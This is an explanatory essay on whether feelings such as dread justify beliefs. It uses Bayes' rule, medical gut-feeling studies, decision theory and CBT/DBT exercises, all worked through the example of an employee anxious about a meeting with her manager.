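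The account suggests asking how the employee could have learned to tell a dismissal meeting from any other. A personnel officer who has sent hundreds of invitations and seen how the meetings ended might have learned to recognise a certain wording without being able to describe it, but an employee who has received three has had little chance to learn.

### Reasoning from an emotion

Emotions might instead support beliefs only through inference. On this view, the personnel officer's dread is like the reading on a pressure gauge. It gives her a reason to expect a dismissal only if she also has reason to believe something like "when I dread a meeting of this kind, it usually ends badly". Harrison leaves open the possibility that emotions support beliefs in a way like this, with the help of other beliefs.

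This view fits the coffee drinker's case well. If the coffee drinker keeps a diary and finds that anxious mornings nearly always come before bad days, they can sensibly use their anxiety to predict a bad day for as long as the coincidence lasts. Their anxiety is then useful evidence, even though it involves no competence. Harrison would say that a dog specialist's fear justifies her belief even if she has never thought about her own record, but on the inferential view she also needs a reason to trust that fear.

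The main difficulty is checking the record. Predictions are straightforward to check, because the employee can write down what she expects and see whether the company dismisses her. Evaluations are harder. To find out whether his guilt is usually right, James would need another way to tell which of his actions were wrong, and a defender of the perceptual theory will say that he must eventually rely on his emotions again. Milona answers that the senses face a similar problem, since we also use perception to find out when perception is reliable.

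The inferential view is therefore more convincing for "they are going to dismiss me" than for "what I did was wrong". It also explains the error in much emotional reasoning, where people rely on a feeling without checking how often it has been right. When that is known, how far the feeling should change a belief is a question of probability.

### How the support can be lost

All sides agree that learning more can remove whatever support an emotion gives a belief. Tappolet, Cowan and Harrison describe that support as prima facie or defeasible. Mitchell allows that some emotions, such as grief, might settle a question, but he too treats the capacity as fallible. Brady denies that emotions justify beliefs in this way at all, so he has even less reason to think they are beyond challenge.

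Sometimes people learn that the belief accompanying an emotion is false. Milona describes a woman who is afraid of a snake near her feet until she recognises it as a harmless corn snake. This fact about the snake would count against her belief that it is dangerous even if she had never been afraid.

Sometimes people learn that an emotion is a poor guide. Milona notes that we have reason to distrust our emotions when we are drunk or being criticised, just as we distrust our eyes in bad light. We may also trust another person's judgement over our own. For example, a teenager who has often found that his mother knows better may take her advice and turn down another beer, however appealing it seems.

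The cause of an emotion can affect whether it is good evidence. Cowan suggests that if you are angry with a colleague because you were already in a bad mood, the mood may undermine the support your anger would otherwise give to the belief that he insulted you. It does not always do so, because a bad mood might also make you more alert to real insults.

Losing this kind of support for a belief does not show that the belief is false. If you discover that your anger came entirely from a headache, you have lost one reason to think your colleague insulted you, but he may still have done so. Similarly, if the employee traces her dread to her bad night's sleep, she still does not know why the manager wants to see her.

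## How much should a feeling change a belief?

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability theory, specifies how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. We can apply it to a feeling, such as the employee's dread, by treating the feeling as an observation. To work out how likely dismissal now is, she needs to know how likely it was before she took the dread into account, and how much more often she feels dread before dismissals than before harmless meetings.

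### Bayes' rule

The rule is simplest with odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. If 2 out of every 100 unexplained meetings end in a dismissal, the odds of dismissal are 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. These are the employee's *prior odds*. They come from the base rate, which is how often something happens in cases of this kind. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Multiplying the two gives the *posterior odds*, which are the odds she should accept after considering the evidence:

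posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the base rate is 2% and the employee feels dread before 90% of dismissals and 60% of harmless meetings. Her likelihood ratio is 90 ÷ 60, or 1.5. Multiplying her prior odds of 1 to 49 by 1.5 gives posterior odds of 1.5 to 49, so the dread should raise her estimated probability of dismissal from 2% to about 3% (1.5 ÷ 50.5).

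A calmer colleague of hers also feels dread before 90% of dismissals, but before only 5% of harmless meetings, so his ratio is 18. If he feels dread about the same sort of meeting, his odds of dismissal become 18 to 49, a probability of about 27%. The table shows the same results as counts.

| In 1,000 unexplained meetings | The employee | Her colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Dread before a dismissal | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
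| Dread before a harmless meeting | 588 of 980 | 49 of 980 |
| Chance of dismissal after dread | 18 in 606 (3%) | 18 in 67 (27%) |
| Chance of dismissal after no dread | 2 in 394 (0.5%) | 2 in 933 (0.2%) |

The two people differ only in how often they feel dread when they aren't about to be dismissed. Someone who affirms the consequent ("if they were going to dismiss me, I would feel dread, and I do") considers the 90% chance of feeling dread if a dismissal is coming, but overlooks the 60% chance of feeling it if one isn't.

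The employee may feel far worse than her colleague ever does, but if she feels sick with dread before 45% of dismissals and 30% of harmless meetings, the ratio for that stronger feeling is still 1.5. Intense dread is better evidence of a dismissal than mild dread only if its ratio is higher.

She could learn more from feeling calm than from feeling dread. She feels no dread before 10% of dismissals and 40% of harmless meetings, so a calm evening should cut her odds of dismissal to a quarter of what they were, while dread should raise them by only half.

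### Always trust or always ignore?

The employee would need a likelihood ratio of about 4,850 for her dread to make her 99% sure of dismissal. She would have to feel dread thousands of times more often before dismissals than before harmless meetings. A ratio that high is unlikely, and so is a ratio of exactly 1, the only value at which she would be right to ignore her dread completely.

In his blog post *Emotions are Bayesian Evidence*, Nanda rejects both extremes for a similar reason. He thinks that being unable to explain how a feeling could track anything is only weak evidence that it is uninformative, though people who value reason often dismiss feelings on that basis. For example, when he gets a new assignment, he is sure that he will start early this time. If he then imagines rushing to finish it at the last minute, he notices that he would not be surprised, and this lack of surprise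 turns out to be the better forecast.

Nanda treats the reliability of a feeling as a question of fact, and the answer differs from one feeling to another. He reports that discomfort is usually a sign that something is bad for him, but that his insecurity about what others think of him is a poor guide to the truth.

He also recommends starting with a strong assumption that emotions matter, because evolution shaped them, but that doesn't follow from Bayes' rule. If evolution made fear err on the side of caution, many fears will be false alarms. Several of his examples concern what makes him happy. His feelings are bound to be good evidence about that, but they may not be as good about other people's plans.

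### Ratios from real cases

Medical researchers have measured likelihood ratios for feelings, since doctors often have a gut feeling about a patient and later learn the diagnosis. Oliva-Fanlo, March and colleagues (2022), in *Prospective Observational Study on the Prevalence and Diagnostic Value*, asked 155 general practitioners in Spain to record their gut feelings about 1,487 patients. Within two months, 4.6% of the patients whose records the researchers could follow were newly diagnosed with cancer or another serious disease. The doctors had felt alarm about 59% of the patients who received such a diagnosis and about 21% of those who did not, a likelihood ratio of 2.8. A patient whose doctor felt alarm therefore had about a 12% chance of serious disease, compared with 4.6% for patients overall.

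A much higher likelihood ratio can still leave a low probability if the base rate is low enough. Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues studied 3,369 children in Belgium who did not seem seriously ill when a doctor assessed them, in *Clinicians’ gut feeling about serious infections in children*. Six of them (0.2%) later went into hospital with a serious infection. Doctors had a feeling that something was wrong with 46 children, including two of the six. The likelihood ratio was 25.5, yet 44 of the 46 alarms were false. Because the estimate depends on two children, the true ratio could plausibly be from about 8 to 82.

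People judging similar illnesses can also have very different ratios. In *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling* (2019), Urbane, Gaidule-Logina and colleagues studied 162 feverish children at a hospital in Riga.

| Who was worried | Worried when the child had a serious bacterial infection | Worried when the child did not | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents | 83% | 59% | 1.4 |
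| Trainee doctors | 61% | 26% | 2.4 |
| Qualified paediatricians | 39% | 8% | 4.9 |

The parents were in much the same position as the employee. They worried about most of the seriously ill children, but also about most of the others, so a doctor could learn little from their worry. The paediatricians felt alarm about fewer of the seriously ill children, but their alarm was stronger evidence of serious illness. The study is small, and the difference between trainees and paediatricians could be due to chance. Some parents also answered up to two days after their child came into hospital, when they may already have heard bad news.

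### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose the manager's message was curt, and the employee has already raised her estimate because of it. If her dread comes only from the curtness, the dread gives her no reason to raise the estimate again.

In another invented example, a salesman's boss sends a curt message before 60% of dismissals and 20% of harmless meetings. The salesman feels dread whenever a message is curt and never otherwise. A curt message has a ratio of 3, so it should raise his estimate of the chance of dismissal from 2% to about 6%. His dread, considered alone, also has a ratio of 3, but it adds no information to the message. If he multiplies by 3 for each, he mistakenly reaches about 16%.

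To avoid this, he has to calculate the ratio for his dread among cases that match in everything he has already counted. He should compare how often he feels dread before dismissals and before harmless meetings, using only those that began with a curt message. He feels dread before all of them, so the ratio is 1 and the dread gives him no further evidence that he will be dismissed.

Doctors' gut feelings may sometimes work like the salesman's dread. *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling* (Turnbull, Lucas and colleagues, 2018) followed more than 8,000 children in England who had coughs and chest infections. When a doctor or nurse had a gut feeling that something was wrong, the child's odds of going into hospital within 30 days were 2.47 times as high. But the clinicians had also recorded signs such as wheezing and fever. Once the researchers accounted for these and other known risks, the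 figure fell to 1.11, too close to 1 to show that the gut feeling added anything. Turnbull and colleagues suggest that the clinicians were using the feeling as a stand-in for signs they had already seen.

A feeling adds evidence when it reflects cues that a person has noticed but not yet taken into account, perhaps because they can't say what the cues were. *Understanding the role of GPs’ gut feelings in diagnosing cancer* (Friedemann Smith, Drew and colleagues, 2020) describes these feelings as a rapid summing up of what a patient says and how the patient looks and behaves. One doctor spoke of noticing a "magnolia colour" in patients she knew well. The reviewers combined four studies and found that the odds of cancer were about four times as high when a doctor had recorded a gut feeling. Weight loss and other symptoms often prompted the feeling, so this figure alone doesn't show how much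 evidence the feeling added beyond the symptoms.

Mills, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *When a parent is worried that their child is getting worse, listen!*, provide better evidence that a carer's worry can add new information. Before each set of measurements such as pulse and temperature, staff at an Australian health service asked parents and other carers whether they were worried that their child was getting worse. Among more than 24,000 children, 6.9% of those with worried carers went into intensive care, compared with 1.8% of the others. In about 19% of cases, the carer's worry came before any abnormal measurement, typically by more than seven hours. Fewer than 5% of carers reported a worry, which may be why their worry was more informative than that of the parents in Riga.

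Van den Bruel and colleagues also found that gut feelings added something to the doctors' assessments. Doctors were more likely to have a gut feeling when a child was drowsy or did not laugh, and especially when the parents said this illness was different from earlier ones. Senior doctors had fewer gut feelings, presumably because they had learned to include these cues in their assessments. Turnbull and colleagues used a similar definition of gut feeling and found no clear link with hospital admission, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule one out. How much a doctor's feeling adds to a thorough examination remains uncertain.

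The employee can apply this by asking what she noticed. If she can name it, she should count it as evidence once and not count the dread as well. If she can't, the dread may come from something in her manager's manner or only from her bad night.

### How often do worries come true?

*Exposing Worry's Deceit* (2020) reports a study of 29 people with generalized anxiety disorder, which involves excessive worry about many things. For 10 days, they wrote down their worries when prompted by their phones or other devices, and they tracked what happened over 30 days. Independent raters then coded the records. Of the worries that contained a prediction, 91.4% did not come true, and the most common result for an individual was that none did. The participants had expected their worries to come true much more often.

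Worry could still be useful evidence even though 91.4% of the worries in the study did not come true. To find the likelihood ratio, we would also need to know how often things went wrong when these people had not worried. If only 3% of similar matters went wrong without a worry, compared with about 9% with one, the worries would be informative. Separately, the study does show that these people greatly overestimated the risk.

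In *Fears and realisations of employment insecurity*, Dickerson and Green (2009) used large surveys to compare workers' expectations of losing their jobs with what later happened. German workers put their chance of losing their job within two years at 21.4% on average, and 9.7% lost it. Australian workers put their chance within one year at 10.1%, and 4.9% lost their jobs.

The workers who were more worried were nevertheless more likely to lose their jobs. Of the Germans who said they were certain to lose their jobs, 42% did, compared with 5.9% of those who said there was no chance. Workers' expectations still predicted job loss after Dickerson and Green accounted for age, education, type of contract and other recorded facts. In *Job Insecurity and Wages*, Campbell, Carruth and colleagues (2007) also found that fear of unemployment predicted later unemployment beyond what such facts could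 explain.

These workers could partly predict whether they would lose their jobs, but much less well than they thought. According to *Job Loss, Subjective Expectations and Household Spending* (2021), a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, each extra percentage point of expected risk went with only 0.10 to 0.18 points of extra actual risk. At that rate, a worker whose estimate rises from 10% to 60% has become only 5 to 9 points more likely to lose their job.

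Workers in the surveys estimated a probability rather than reporting a feeling, so their answers combine dread with whatever else they knew. A man who has seen his firm's orders dry up has private information, but it comes from the orders, and we can't tell from the surveys whether his fear would have added anything to it.

### Keeping a record

The employee can estimate her own likelihood ratio by writing down how she feels before each meeting and what happens at it. *Approaching Cognitive Behavior Therapy For Generalized Anxiety Disorder* describes a similar form used in therapy, on which clients write a worry, its date and the outcome they fear, in enough detail for a film director to stage the scene. The detail matters because almost any meeting could seem to confirm a prediction as vague as "It will go badly." Once the outcome is known, clients rate whether it was better or worse than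 they expected and how well they coped.

She could use a list of her worries to work out how often they come true, but to calculate the ratio she also has to record the meetings she felt calm about. Suppose she got bad news at 10 of 50 meetings, and had felt dread before 8 of those 10 and before 24 of the other 40. Her ratio is 80% divided by 60%, or about 1.3.

She had to count bad news of every sort because nobody is dismissed often enough to judge from dismissals alone. This assumes that her dread predicts a dismissal about as well as it predicts a smaller disappointment. Even if it does, a few cases can mislead her. If she felt dread before all three of her bad meetings, her record looks perfect, but someone who feels dread before only half of bad meetings would get the same result one time in eight. Her colleague has a similar problem with false alarms. If he has felt dread before one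 of 20 harmless meetings, a second false alarm would halve his ratio and lower his estimate from 27% to about 16%.

Harmless meetings are common, and they are enough to limit the ratio. If the employee feels dread before 60% of them, her ratio can't be more than 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7, even if she feels dread before every dismissal. With a base rate of 2%, her dread could then justify an estimate of at most about 3.3%.

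A written record is more reliable than memory. *Approaching Cognitive Behavior Therapy For Generalized Anxiety Disorder* gives the example of people who worry every day about being late for work and don't notice that they always arrive on time. *Worry and Positive Episodes in the Daily Lives of Individuals* recommends recording worries as they happen, because people recall them inaccurately later. The employee should write down her dread before the meeting, because afterwards she may remember dreading every meeting that went badly, whether or not she did.

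Acting on a feeling can also make it look more or less accurate than it is. The Spanish doctors ordered laboratory tests for 62% of the patients who alarmed them and 41% of those who did not, so they had a better chance of finding disease where they expected it. Treatment can make a feeling look less accurate. In England, clinicians prescribed antibiotics to 82% of the children who gave them a bad feeling and 26% of the others. If the drugs kept any of the first group out of hospital, those alarms would wrongly count as false. Turnbull and colleagues doubt that this happened often, since other studies found that antibiotics did not reduce admissions for such infections.

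*Heart Rate Variability Moderates the Association Between Beliefs About Worry* notes that feared events rarely happen, so people can come to believe that worrying prevents them. Sometimes the belief is partly right, because a worker who fears dismissal may work harder and keep her job, or may leave before the company can act. But Dickerson and Green found that workers who expected to lose their jobs were only slightly more likely to quit, which doesn't explain much of why workers overestimate their risk of job loss. The employee can allow for this effect by noting what she did because of the dread. If she spent the evening preparing for the meeting and it went well, that is weaker evidence that her dread was a false alarm than if it had gone well without preparation.

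## How does decision theory keep fears and wishes apart from expectations?

When the employee counts her dread as evidence, her estimate of the chance of dismissal rises only from 2% to about 3%. She still has to decide what to do this evening, and losing her job would be very bad for her. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, lets her take into account how bad the loss would be without changing her estimate of how likely it is.

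### Probability and utility

The standard rule is to choose the act with the highest *expected utility*. A probability measures how likely an outcome is, and a utility measures how much it matters to the person choosing. To find the expected utility of an act, she multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

expected utility = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

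Here x₁ to xₙ are the possible outcomes, p₁ to pₙ are their probabilities if she performs the act, and u(x) is the utility of an outcome. According to *Rediscovering Risk*, this has been the dominant model of risk in economics and public policy.

Fears and wishes belong in the utilities. A £10 million jackpot matters more to a gambler than a £1 million one, but that doesn't make his ticket any more likely to win. The employee's fear of losing her job may reflect how much worse her life would be without it, so she should give dismissal a very low utility while keeping its probability at 3%.

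Utilities can also account for caution. Money usually matters less to people the more they have, so losing £1,000 hurts more than gaining £1,000 helps. A homeowner can therefore sensibly pay £200 for fire insurance even if she thinks a fire is unlikely and her average loss from fires would be only £150.

How much an outcome matters to someone can indirectly affect its probability, as when a worker who fears dismissal works harder and keeps her job. Her fear lowers her risk of dismissal only through the extra work, which she can count as evidence like any other fact.

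### What she could do tonight

Suppose the employee is considering three actions. She could save the contact details of people who might give her a reference, because she would lose access to the company directory if she were dismissed. She could cancel an expensive holiday. Or she could resign before anyone can dismiss her. The table gives invented utilities for each action, compared with doing nothing.

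| Act | If the company would dismiss her | If it would not | Worth doing if the chance of dismissal is above | Average result at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write down the contact details | Saves 50, costs 1 | Costs 1 | 2% | +0.5 |
| Cancel the holiday | Saves 80 | Costs 20 | 20% | −17 |
| Resign | Saves 20 | Costs 200 | About 91% | −193.4 |

If p is the probability of dismissal, writing down the details is worthwhile when 50p is greater than 1, so when p is above 2%. Resigning is worthwhile only when 20p is greater than 200(1 − p), so when p is above 200 ÷ 220, or about 91%.

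So at 3% she should write down the details, keep the holiday and go to the meeting. She can take the precaution while believing she will almost certainly keep her job. Her dread helps to justify the precaution, which would only have broken even at the base rate of 2%. To justify resigning, the dread would need a likelihood ratio of 490, but its ratio is 1.5.

She would be wrong to raise her estimate of the risk to 30% just because dismissal would be terrible. At 30%, cancelling the holiday appears to gain her 10 units on average, when it really loses her 17. The utilities in the table already include how bad dismissal would be, so if she raises the probability as well, she counts the same fear twice.

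### Beliefs before desires

Elster's chapter *Rational choice* (2015) sets out three requirements for a rational act. The act must be the best one given the person's beliefs, those beliefs must fit the available evidence as closely as possible, and the person must have put the right amount of effort into gathering that evidence. Desires help determine both the act and how much evidence is worth gathering. Because her job matters to her, the employee has good reason to ring a colleague and ask what he has heard. But what she concludes from his answer should not depend on what she hopes or fears.

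Elster adds that people must reach their beliefs in the right way. He says that smokers and non-smokers both overestimate the dangers of smoking because of how they process information about it, but smokers also play down the risks to suit themselves. If the two errors cancel out, a smoker ends up with the same belief as an unbiased observer, but that does not make the smoker rational. Similarly, if dread pushed the employee's estimate up to 30% and her wish to keep the job pulled it back down to 3%, she would have the right number by luck. She could easily be wrong on an evening when she was more afraid.

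The essayist Eliezer Yudkowsky similarly distinguishes between emotion's role in helping us perceive how things are and its role in motivating us to act. One emotion may do both, but he argues that its role in motivating us should not affect what we believe. He imagines someone who believes that a goblin in the closet ties their shoelaces together. Whether this makes them furious or doesn't bother them at all, they should expect to find the laces tied, because what happens in the closet doesn't depend on their mood.

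Yudkowsky also calls an emotion irrational if it rests on a mistaken belief or on bad thinking. *Feeling (instrumentally) Rational*, a blog post written in reply, objects that this standard applies only to beliefs. No theorem of probability implies that anyone should feel sad about a loss, so the post judges emotions by whether they help people get what they want. By Yudkowsky's standard, intense dread would be reasonable if the employee had good grounds to think dismissal certain. By the post's standard, it might still be bad if it kept her awake before a meeting where she needed to negotiate. One commenter thinks the two writers disagree only about the word "rational". That seems right, since neither of them thinks she should expect dismissal because she dreads it.

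### Why a good alarm is usually wrong

The calculation for the small precaution also explains why a well-designed alarm can give mostly false alarms. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, applies it to the body's defences, such as anxiety, pain, vomiting and cough. These usually do little harm compared with the harm they can prevent, so we should expect evolution to have produced defences that often respond when there is no danger. We accept smoke detectors that react to burnt toast for the same reason.

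Nesse gives the example of an animal that hears a noise which might be a lion. If fleeing gives complete protection, it should flee whenever

probability of a lion > cost of fleeing ÷ cost of being caught

If fleeing burns 100 calories and an attack does as much harm as losing 10,000, the animal should flee whenever the chance of a lion is above 1%. The same rule gave the employee her threshold of 2%, or 1 ÷ 50.

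Nesse concludes that 99% of the animal's responses will be false alarms. This is an upper limit, because the animal will also flee from noises that are much more likely to come from lions. But even a perfectly adjusted alarm could be wrong nearly every time, so frequent false alarms don't prove that someone's fear is faulty.

Even a well-adjusted alarm can go off when danger is unlikely. An animal can be right to run from a noise that is probably the wind. But if it could form beliefs and took its fear to mean that a lion was there, it might be wrong 99 times out of 100. In emotional reasoning, people make this mistake by treating a feeling that may be set to go off at a 1% chance of danger as if it went off only when danger was nearly certain.

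The principle depends on the response doing little harm. *The evolution of personality disorders* notes that an alarm system that goes off repeatedly wastes energy, interferes with other activities and damages the body in the long run. If these effects made fleeing as harmful as losing 500 calories rather than 100, the threshold would rise from 1% to 5%. Writing down some contact details takes the employee very little effort, but an evening of dread before every meeting might do her a great deal of harm.

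More information also helps. Nesse points out that when signs of danger are easier to tell from harmless noise, an alarm can go off less often without becoming less safe. He adds that doctors can often block a defence with drugs safely, because the defence is often stronger than the situation requires, but suppressing a patient's cough after surgery can lead to pneumonia. Always ignoring fear would carry a similar risk. Someone who takes easy precautions gets much of the protection without having to believe the danger is real.

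### When the feeling makes the choice

People do not always choose as expected utility theory recommends. In *Risk as Feelings* (2001), Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues argue that people respond to a risk in two ways. They judge how likely and how bad the outcomes are, and they have an immediate emotional reaction. When the two conflict, the emotion often determines what they do.

Loewenstein and colleagues distinguish *anticipatory* emotions, which people feel now because of a risk, from *anticipated* emotions, which they expect to feel later. The employee's dread tonight is anticipatory, while the embarrassment she would feel telling her family she had lost her job is anticipated. That embarrassment fits easily into expected utility theory as part of what makes dismissal bad.

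A feeling can affect a choice without changing what the person believes is likely. Slovic, Peters and colleagues, in *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making*, describe an experiment in which people could win $1 by drawing a red jelly bean from a bowl. Many chose a bowl with 7 red beans in 100 over one with 1 in 10. They said they knew the odds were worse but felt they had a better chance with more red beans.

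Other evidence comes from decisions made for someone else. Loewenstein and colleagues report a study by Eisenberg, Baron and Seligman in which people who were anxious much of the time preferred safer options when choosing for themselves, but not when choosing for a hypothetical other person. If they had believed that bad outcomes were more likely, they should have been cautious for the other person too. Their own fear of the risk seems to have made the difference. The employee might therefore ask herself what she would advise a colleague who had received the same message.

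Vivid descriptions can have a large effect because people react to what they picture. In one study that Loewenstein and colleagues cite, people offered more for flight insurance covering death from "terrorist acts" than for insurance covering death from all possible causes. This is inconsistent with expected utility, since the second policy also covers terrorism.

The wording of a probability can affect even professionals' decisions. Slovic and colleagues describe a study in which forensic psychologists and psychiatrists decided whether to discharge a patient from a mental hospital. When they read that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would commit an act of violence, 41% refused to discharge the patient. When they read that similar patients had a 20% chance of doing so, only 21% refused. Follow-up studies suggested that the first wording made people picture violent patients, while the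 second made them picture one person who was unlikely to hurt anyone.

### Kisses and electric shocks

A feeling that depends on picturing an outcome may hardly change with the outcome's probability. In experiments from the 1960s and 1970s, people waited through a countdown that might end in a painful electric shock. Loewenstein and colleagues report that people's bodies reacted more when they expected a stronger shock, but that the probability of the shock made no difference unless it was zero. The employee may likewise feel much the same dread at a 3% chance of dismissal as at 60%, so working out that the chance is 3% may not calm her.

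Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee tested whether people's choices are less sensitive to probability when the outcome is emotional. They asked people how much they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20, or a chance of a brief but painful shock. Loewenstein and colleagues report the results from a 1999 version of the study.

| Outcome to avoid | Payment at a 1% chance | Payment at a 99% chance |
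|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| An electric shock | $7 | $10 |

Someone who would pay $10 to avoid a 99% chance of a shock should, on the simplest calculation, pay about 10 cents to avoid a 1% chance. These people would pay $7. They also offered more than the 20 cents it is worth to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20, but they exaggerated much less.

In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001) concluded that people may treat probability and value as independent when comparing sums of money, but not when some outcomes are more emotional than others. In another of their experiments, 40 people imagined choosing between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. The kiss was chosen by 35% when the prize was certain, and by 70% when there was only a 1% chance of getting the chosen prize. The kiss apparently kept more of its appeal than the $50 did when the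 chance was small.

This result did not replicate. *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018) repeated the kiss experiment with 7,218 people, and 51% chose the kiss when it was certain and 47% when it was unlikely, a small difference in the opposite direction. *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications, lists no other attempt to repeat the work. *Many Labs 2* did not repeat the experiment about paying to avoid shocks, so the figures from that experiment remain untested.

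*A shocking experiment* (2007) comes closest to a test. The researchers had people choose between gambles in which they could receive real shocks. The participants gave probabilities the wrong weight, but in much the same way as people in earlier studies of money. This suggests that the distortion is general and that emotional outcomes do not make it worse. However, people who make a series of choices about shocks may start to treat them as routine.

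Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz (2014), in *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice*, did find a difference between emotional outcomes and money. They asked 40 students how much they would pay to avoid each of 12 drug side effects, such as memory loss and fever. The students then chose between pairs of drugs, and between pairs of gambles in which the sums they had named replaced the side effects. Suppose a student would pay 20 francs to avoid fever and 25 to avoid insomnia, and one drug has a 15% chance of causing fever while the other has a 10% chance of causing insomnia. The average loss is 3 francs for the first drug and 2.5 for the second, so the second is better. A student who ignored the probabilities and avoided the worse side effect would choose the first.

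The students chose the option with the smaller average loss 61% of the time when the losses were money, but only 49% of the time when the losses were side effects. On average, they reversed 46% of their choices between the two versions. People choosing at random would reverse about half, so some of these reversals may just be inconsistency. Pachur and colleagues tried to allow for random choice, and concluded that people more often ignored probabilities when the outcomes were side effects. In a further study, people paid less attention to the probabilities when choosing between side effects.

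There is good evidence that people give small chances too much weight, but it is much less certain that strong emotion increases this tendency.

### Dread is also a cost

People who would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a shock may be judging the probability correctly and paying to spare themselves the dread of waiting. Their answers fit someone who would pay about $7 to avoid the dread, at any probability above zero, and another $3 to avoid the shock itself if it were certain. This person would pay about $7 at a 1% chance and $10 at 99%. The experiment doesn't show that people were thinking this way, but if they were, their choices were reasonable.

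The economists Andrew Caplin and John Leahy added such feelings to expected utility theory in 2001. In the standard theory, utility depends only on what happens, but in their model it also depends on how people feel while they wait, and those feelings depend on what they believe is coming. The employee's 3% estimate therefore determines how much weight she gives to dismissal and also affects how bad her evening is.

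In the standard theory, learning the purpose of the meeting early has no value to her unless the answer could change what she does, but in Caplin and Leahy's model, asking may be worth it just to end the dread. Suppose she would feel 4 units of dread over the evening at a 3% chance of dismissal, none if she knew she was safe, and 30 if she knew she would be dismissed. If she asks her manager and gets an honest answer, her average dread falls from 4 units to 0.9 (3% of 30). That 3.1-unit drop outweighs 1 unit of discomfort from sending an awkward email.

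A colleague who can almost forget about a 3% risk might do better not to ask. If the uncertainty causes him only 0.5 units of dread, asking would raise his average dread to 0.9. People may avoid medical checks for a similar reason. Loewenstein and colleagues mention suggestions that fear of cancer keeps some women from examining their breasts. Skipping a check can be a terrible choice even if it spares someone anxiety, because it may delay treatment.

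Caplin and Leahy also show that people with such feelings may not stick to their plans. On Monday the employee might plan to move to a safer but duller job on Friday, to spare herself a week of worry about her present one. By Friday the week is over, and she may prefer to stay.

None of this gives her a reason to change her estimate. Her dread belongs with the utilities, as one more thing that matters to her. It might justify sending an email, but not resigning. At a 3% chance of dismissal, resigning leaves her 193.4 units worse off on average, so it would make sense only if her dread were almost as bad as losing her job for nothing.

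### Choosing a comfortable belief

Another model does let feelings influence beliefs. In "Optimal Expectations" (2005), the economists Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker assume that people enjoy looking forward to good things, so they benefit from optimism. But optimism also leads them to make worse decisions. In the model, people hold the beliefs that best balance this enjoyment against the harm from worse decisions. Brunnermeier and Parker do not suppose that anyone consciously chooses beliefs this way.

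The model predicts that people will be at least slightly too optimistic, because even a little extra hope is pleasant straight away, while a small error in a belief usually makes decisions only very slightly worse. Suppose each percentage point in the employee's estimate causes her 1 unit of dread. If she lowered her estimate from 3% to 2.1%, she would feel 0.9 units less dread and still take the precaution, so the error would do no harm. If she believed that dismissal was impossible, she would feel 3 units less dread but skip the precaution, which would leave her 0.5 units worse off on average, so by this measure the false belief would be best for her.

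In this model, a wish can therefore affect how likely an outcome seems, which the separation between probability and utility rules out. The model may describe a gambler who enjoys hoping to win, but it doesn't fit the employee, who expects the worst and suffers for it. It also doesn't fit the German workers in Dickerson and Green's surveys, who put their risk of losing their jobs at about twice the true rate. If they had held beliefs for comfort, they should have underestimated the risk.

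The model would also be hard to use as advice. To know how optimistic she could safely be, the employee would first have to work out that the chance of dismissal was about 3%, and then make herself forget that figure.

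## How can a person test what a feeling claims?

Cognitive therapists use several exercises to test the claim that comes with a feeling, without trying to argue the feeling away. The employee can still dread tomorrow's meeting while she checks whether the company is likely to dismiss her there. *Driving cognitive change* (Warnock-Parkes, Thew and colleagues, 2025), a guide for therapists who treat anxiety disorders, suggests introducing the idea by asking whether a judge should convict someone because the judge feels that they are guilty.

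### The thought record

On a thought record, a person writes down an upsetting thought and the evidence for and against it. Beck's early version asked patients to answer each gloomy thought with a "rational response". According to Psychology Tools' *What To Try When The CBT Thought Records Don't Work*, Padesky and Greenberger later added two columns for the evidence. Moorey (2023) explains in *Three ways to change your mind* that people also rate how strong the emotion is and how much they believe the thought, both before and after looking at the evidence.

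The employee might fill in the form like this.

| Step | What she writes |
|---|---|
| Situation | My manager sent a message asking to see me at ten tomorrow. It gave no reason. |
| Feeling | Dread, 85 out of 100 |
| Thought | "They are going to dismiss me at this meeting." I believe this 80%. |
| Evidence for | The message gave no reason. I handed in a report late last month, and my manager complained. |
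| Evidence against | My manager calls a meeting like this every few months, and nobody has lost a job at one. My last review was good. |
| Balanced thought | "My manager may want to talk about the late report, or about something I haven't thought of. Dismissal is possible but unlikely." |
| Ratings afterwards | I believe the first thought 10%. Dread, 60 out of 100. |

Her first thought may have been "What if they dismiss me?" or "I can't bear this." She can't collect evidence for a question or an expression of distress, so she has to turn it into a claim before she fills in the rest.

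She leaves out her manager's politeness this morning, which wasn't evidence either way. The form doesn't prompt her to check whether each item is evidence, so people can easily fill the "evidence for" column with anything that fits the thought. The missing reason barely belongs there, since her manager often doesn't give one.

She should also weigh the entries rather than just count them. The history of harmless meetings is far more informative than the late report because it gives her a rough base rate. Even her final 10% is probably too high, since Bayes' rule gave about 3% with the invented figures used earlier.

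The employee's dread falls much less than her belief does. *Facilitating reappraisal in anxiety disorders*, from the Beck Institute, describes patients who know they are safe but still feel unsafe. If she took her remaining dread as a sign that the exercise had failed, she would again be treating a feeling as evidence.

### Checking the facts

The psychologist Marsha Linehan developed dialectical behaviour therapy for people with intense emotions, many of them suicidal. In one of its exercises, "check the facts", a person starts from an emotion and checks whether it fits the situation. The employee would go through six steps.

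1. She names the emotion, which is dread.
2. She describes what prompted it, using only what she saw or heard. "My manager asked to see me at ten" is a description, but "my manager summoned me" already contains an interpretation.
3. She writes down her interpretation and thinks of others. Her manager might want to discuss dismissal, the late report, a new project or the holiday rota.
4. She asks what threat she is assuming and how likely it is. The threat is losing her job, and her estimate is now about 3%.
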